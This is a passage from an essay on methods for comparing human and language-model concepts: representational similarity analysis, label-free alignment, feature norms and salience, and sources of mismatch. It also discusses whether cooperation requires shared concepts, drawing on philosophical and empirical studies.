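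*Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a full table of distances captures the information that any linear readout could recover, provided the noise is equal in all directions. Because systems A and B have identical similarities, a simple probe could recover each of B's features from A. For example, A has no column for quacking, but adding its columns for flying and swimming, subtracting the one for giving milk and halving the result gives 1 for the duck and 0 for everything else.

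This equivalence holds only for the concepts in the table. Suppose a researcher adds a goose, whose features are "flies" and "swims" in system A and "has a heart" and "honks" in system B. The similarity between the goose and the duck is 1 in A but only 0.5 in B. Testing a match on new concepts is therefore a good way to find out whether it came from the same features.

### Can networks of different sizes mean the same thing?

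In the 1990s, philosophers had much of the argument that researchers are now having about RSA. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a space whose dimensions correspond to properties, so two people could have similar concepts without having identical ones. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, objected that this works only if people's spaces have the same dimensions. If one person knows how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara and another has never heard of Guadalajara, their spaces differ, and Churchland's theory does not define how similar their concepts of Nebraska are.

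Churchland's answer relied on an experiment that Laakso and Cottrell reported in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998). They trained neural networks to do the same classification task, with different encodings of the input and different numbers of internal units. They measured the distances between internal states within each network, compared those distances across networks, as RSA does, and found that the networks had reached similar states.

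Fodor and Lepore replied that this solves a different problem, because the dimensions in the experiment are units in a network, while those in Churchland's theory are properties such as hardness. Showing that two networks arrange their states alike does not show that those states have the same meaning. Fodor and Lepore also imagined two people who agree on how hard, black and heavy rocks are, but one of them has a further dimension for being alive and believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock are hardly similar, even though they agree on every dimension they share.

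The rock example is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion of comparing only the shared dimensions. It is weaker against comparing distances over a varied set of concepts. If the set includes turtles, the second person's rock will be unusually close to them, and the distances will show the disagreement. The objection about meaning is harder to answer, because systems A and B have identical distances but different features. Laakso and Cottrell's networks had also all learned the same categories, so there was little doubt about what their states referred to. With a person and a language model, what the states refer to is part of what researchers want to find out.

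### Pairing concepts without their names

Researchers usually know in advance which row of a model's table is *robin*. A stricter test removes the names and searches for the pairing of rows that makes the two tables agree best. Ten concepts allow more than 3.6 million pairings. The search succeeds only if each concept has a distinctive pattern of similarities. In systems A and B, it would match the hammer correctly but could not tell the duck, the bat and the whale apart, because all six ways of pairing the animals fit equally well.

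Roads and Love (2020), in *Learning as the unsupervised alignment of conceptual systems*, studied such pairings with systems built from text, images and sound. They found that concepts tend to keep a recognisable pattern from one system to another, and that pairing them becomes easier when there are more of them. Kawakita and colleagues applied the idea to people's similarity ratings of 93 colours. Their program could match the colours without labels between groups of people with typical colour vision, but not between those groups and colour-blind participants. In a related study, they found that GPT-4's colour similarities aligned well with those of people with typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's less well.

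This test can detect errors that a correlation hides, such as the invented model's reversal of the order within animals and within tools. With the names removed, the model's table agrees perfectly with people's if people's duck is paired with the model's salmon, and that wrong pairing would expose the reversal. But even a correct pairing shows only that two systems relate things in the same way. Two people could agree on all the relations among 93 colours and still experience red differently, and the test would not detect the difference.

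### Features that come to mind and features that decide membership

The arguments so far apply to any table of similarities, but feature norms have a further limitation, because what people say about a thing may not be what makes it that kind of thing. *Salient semantics* (Reuter, 2024) illustrates this with sharks. Sharks are necessarily fish. They all have five to seven pairs of gills, but they could evolve more, so this feature is universal without being necessary. Most sharks are predatory, so that feature is typical. Hardly any sharks attack humans, so that feature isn't necessary, universal or typical, but it is salient, meaning that it stands out when people think of sharks.

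People list a feature more often if most members of the kind have it and if it has high cue validity, which is the probability that something belongs to the kind given that it has the feature. Suppose a sea contains 1,000 fish, ten of them sharks, and only one fish, a shark, attacks people. Attacking people then has a cue validity of 100% for sharks, although only 10% of them do it. All the sharks have gills, but so do the other fish, so the cue validity of gills is 1%. For the same reason, people are very unlikely to list "has a kidney" for humans.

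A model could list the same features for *shark* as people do and still apply the word wrongly, for example by counting any fish that bites swimmers. It could also produce a very different list and classify every fish correctly. To test which fish a model counts as sharks, researchers need cases where a shark lacks a typical feature or another fish has it, such as a harmless shark and a dangerous fish that isn't a shark.

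Reuter argues that salient features can matter more than necessary ones, as they do for the concept of a conspiracy theory. Philosophers commonly define a conspiracy theory as a theory about a conspiracy, which leaves open whether the theory is a bad one. A model that applied this definition strictly might miss much of what people mean by the phrase.

For vehicles, Tversky found that a combination of shared and distinctive listed features correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.87. The correlation rose to 0.94 when the weights of the features were fitted to those ratings. The increase comes partly from fitting the same data, but Tversky gives another reason for it. People may often mention a feature because it is easy to name or recall, even if it has little effect on similarity.

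Feature lists also reveal little about why features go together. In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), Murphy and Medin argued that people's concepts depend on their explanations of how things work. Someone who sees a guest jump into a swimming pool fully clothed may conclude that the guest is drunk because the behaviour fits a belief about what alcohol does, although nobody would list "jumps into pools" as a feature of *drunk*. According to Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, Murphy and Medin concluded that similarity is too flexible to explain categories and is at least partly a result of how people already understand them.

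Suppose a person and a model both list "has wings", "has light bones" and "flies" for a bird. The person believes wings and light bones make flight possible, while the model has only learned that the three phrases occur together. Their rows in the table would be identical. A researcher could look for the difference by asking what would happen to a bird with heavier bones, or whether a bird that had lost its wings would still be a bird.

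### Strongly encoded or actually used

Measures based on a model's internal numbers give the most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what determines the model's behaviour. For example, a network might represent each animal by two numbers, one for whether it is a mammal (10 or 0) and one for whether it is dangerous (1 or 0). The squared distance between two animals is then 100 if they differ only in being mammals, and 1 if they differ only in danger. If the next layer multiplies the mammal number by zero and uses the danger number to decide whether to flee, the decision depends only on danger. An RSA of the two numbers would still suggest that danger hardly matters.

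Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found imbalances of this kind in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks to compute several features, which let them check that a network had learned each one. Even when networks computed a simple and a complex feature equally well, the simple one tended to account for more of the variation in their internal numbers. Features learned earlier also tended to account for more of it.

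Another problem arises when two properties occur together in the test materials. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that RSA studies of image models and primate vision have produced contradictory findings partly because researchers drew the wrong conclusions about mechanisms. For example, a test might use two photographs of wolves in snow and two of dogs on grass. One system represents only the animal and another only the background, and each gives a similarity of 1 to pairs that match on that property and 0 to pairs that don't. Their similarity tables are identical, so the correlation between them is 1. If the same systems are tested with one photograph of each combination (a wolf in snow, a wolf on grass, a dog in snow and a dog on grass), the correlation becomes −0.5.

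Defenders of RSA can partly answer this objection by rescaling the internal numbers so that random noise is equally strong in every direction. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* makes its claim about linear readouts under this condition. The rescaling gives more weight to weak but reliable signals, which makes sense for brain recordings because they vary from one trial to the next. But a language model normally computes the same internal numbers every time it processes the same text, so there is no comparable noise to set the scale.

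Defenders of RSA can also say that it is meant to describe what information is available in a system, and that the mistake is treating it as evidence of what the system uses. That seems right, and it is compatible with Dujmović and colleagues' criticism. Finding out what a model uses requires interventions like those used to follow up a successful probe.

### Possible causes of a mismatch

According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), researchers can use such comparisons to check how well one system models another or to find out where the two differ. Locating a real difference takes particular care, because many flaws in a study can also lower the match. Each check below changes one part of the comparison and keeps the rest the same.

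| Possible cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Four people list a property and the cutoff is five | Repeat the human study with new people and the same method |
| Task | People list properties, but the model rates them | Give people and the model the same task, then repeat with a different one |
| Population | The norm describes trout as game fish, and the model describes them as river fish | Give the same task to another group of people |
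| Coding | Coders merge "cloth" and "fabric" in only one set of answers | Recode both sets by the same rules, without telling coders which is which |
| Prompting | The model takes "do you experience" as a question about itself | Reword the question in several ways and compare the results |
| A real difference | The model lacks the information that horses have eyes | Use the supposed difference to predict answers to new questions |

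Researchers should recode existing answers before recruiting people in another country, because recoding costs less. They also have to avoid trying twenty prompts and reporting only the best one, since some will do well by luck. They can instead choose the prompt using half of the concepts and score the model on the other half.

Ruling out the first five causes does not prove that what remains is a difference in concepts, because there may be another cause nobody has thought of. The last check provides positive evidence. If FLAN-T5 lacked the information that horses have eyes, it should also answer incorrectly when asked whether a blindfold would stop a horse from seeing. If it answers correctly, its original "no" probably had more to do with the question than with its concept of a horse.

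Researchers who find a real difference between human and model concepts still have to explain it. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* lists experience, training tasks and goals, and architecture as factors that shape what a system represents. Comparing commercial models rarely separates these factors, so researchers would have to train models that differ in only one.

### Does cooperation require the same concepts?

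People cooperate well even though their concepts differ. In *Avoiding Conflict*, Kabbach and Herbelot (2021) question the common view that speakers understand one another because growing up in the same community has given them similar concepts. They cite studies in which agreement between people ranged from 0.44 to 0.63 for rating the similarity of word pairs, and from only 0.07 to 0.18 for naming computer functions. People even differ over what counts as a mug, a cup or a bowl when the width changes or the handle is removed.

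To explore how speakers might coordinate, Kabbach and Herbelot built word embeddings from different collections of text and treated each set of embeddings as a speaker. They then selected dimensions for each speaker so that its similarity ratings would fit a given set of word pairs. Better agreement on those pairs did not reliably make the speakers' whole spaces more alike. Using dimensions that did not correlate with each other could often bring two spaces closer together. Kabbach and Herbelot conclude that communication is more about avoiding conflict than about agreeing as much as possible.

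The simulation shows that this kind of compatibility is possible, but it is weak evidence about real conversation because it didn't involve following instructions or detecting misunderstandings. Compatibility is still plausible in everyday cases. If one person calls something a mug because it has a handle and another because it has thick sides, "pass me the mug" will work whenever the only mug on the table has both. It may fail if the table has a thin-sided cup with a handle and a thick-sided cup without one.

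Fodor and Lepore give a reason to take such failures seriously, which is that a small difference can matter more than all the similarities. An imitation diamond is very similar to a real one, and a landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without. A model whose concept of consent matched people's in 99% of cases could still do serious harm in the remaining 1%. Whether compatible concepts are enough therefore depends on how often the differences come up and how much they matter, which an overall similarity score can't measure.

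Cooperation may also depend less on sharing a concept than on understanding the other person's. In Rane and colleagues' example of the child who thinks a tall glass holds more juice, an adult can see why the child feels cheated without adopting the child's idea of volume. In their maze simulations, the successful observer represented both the real maze and the walker's picture of it. Similarly, a model could organise its concepts differently from people's and still cooperate with them, if it could predict how people apply their concepts and took that into account.

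A closer match may still be worth wanting, because a system that has learned to predict people's past judgements about harm may predict badly in a situation unlike any it has seen. A system that shares their concept would be more likely to apply it there as they would. Testing this requires unfamiliar cases on which people largely agree, since a system could get familiar ones right just by having a good record of how people have used the word.
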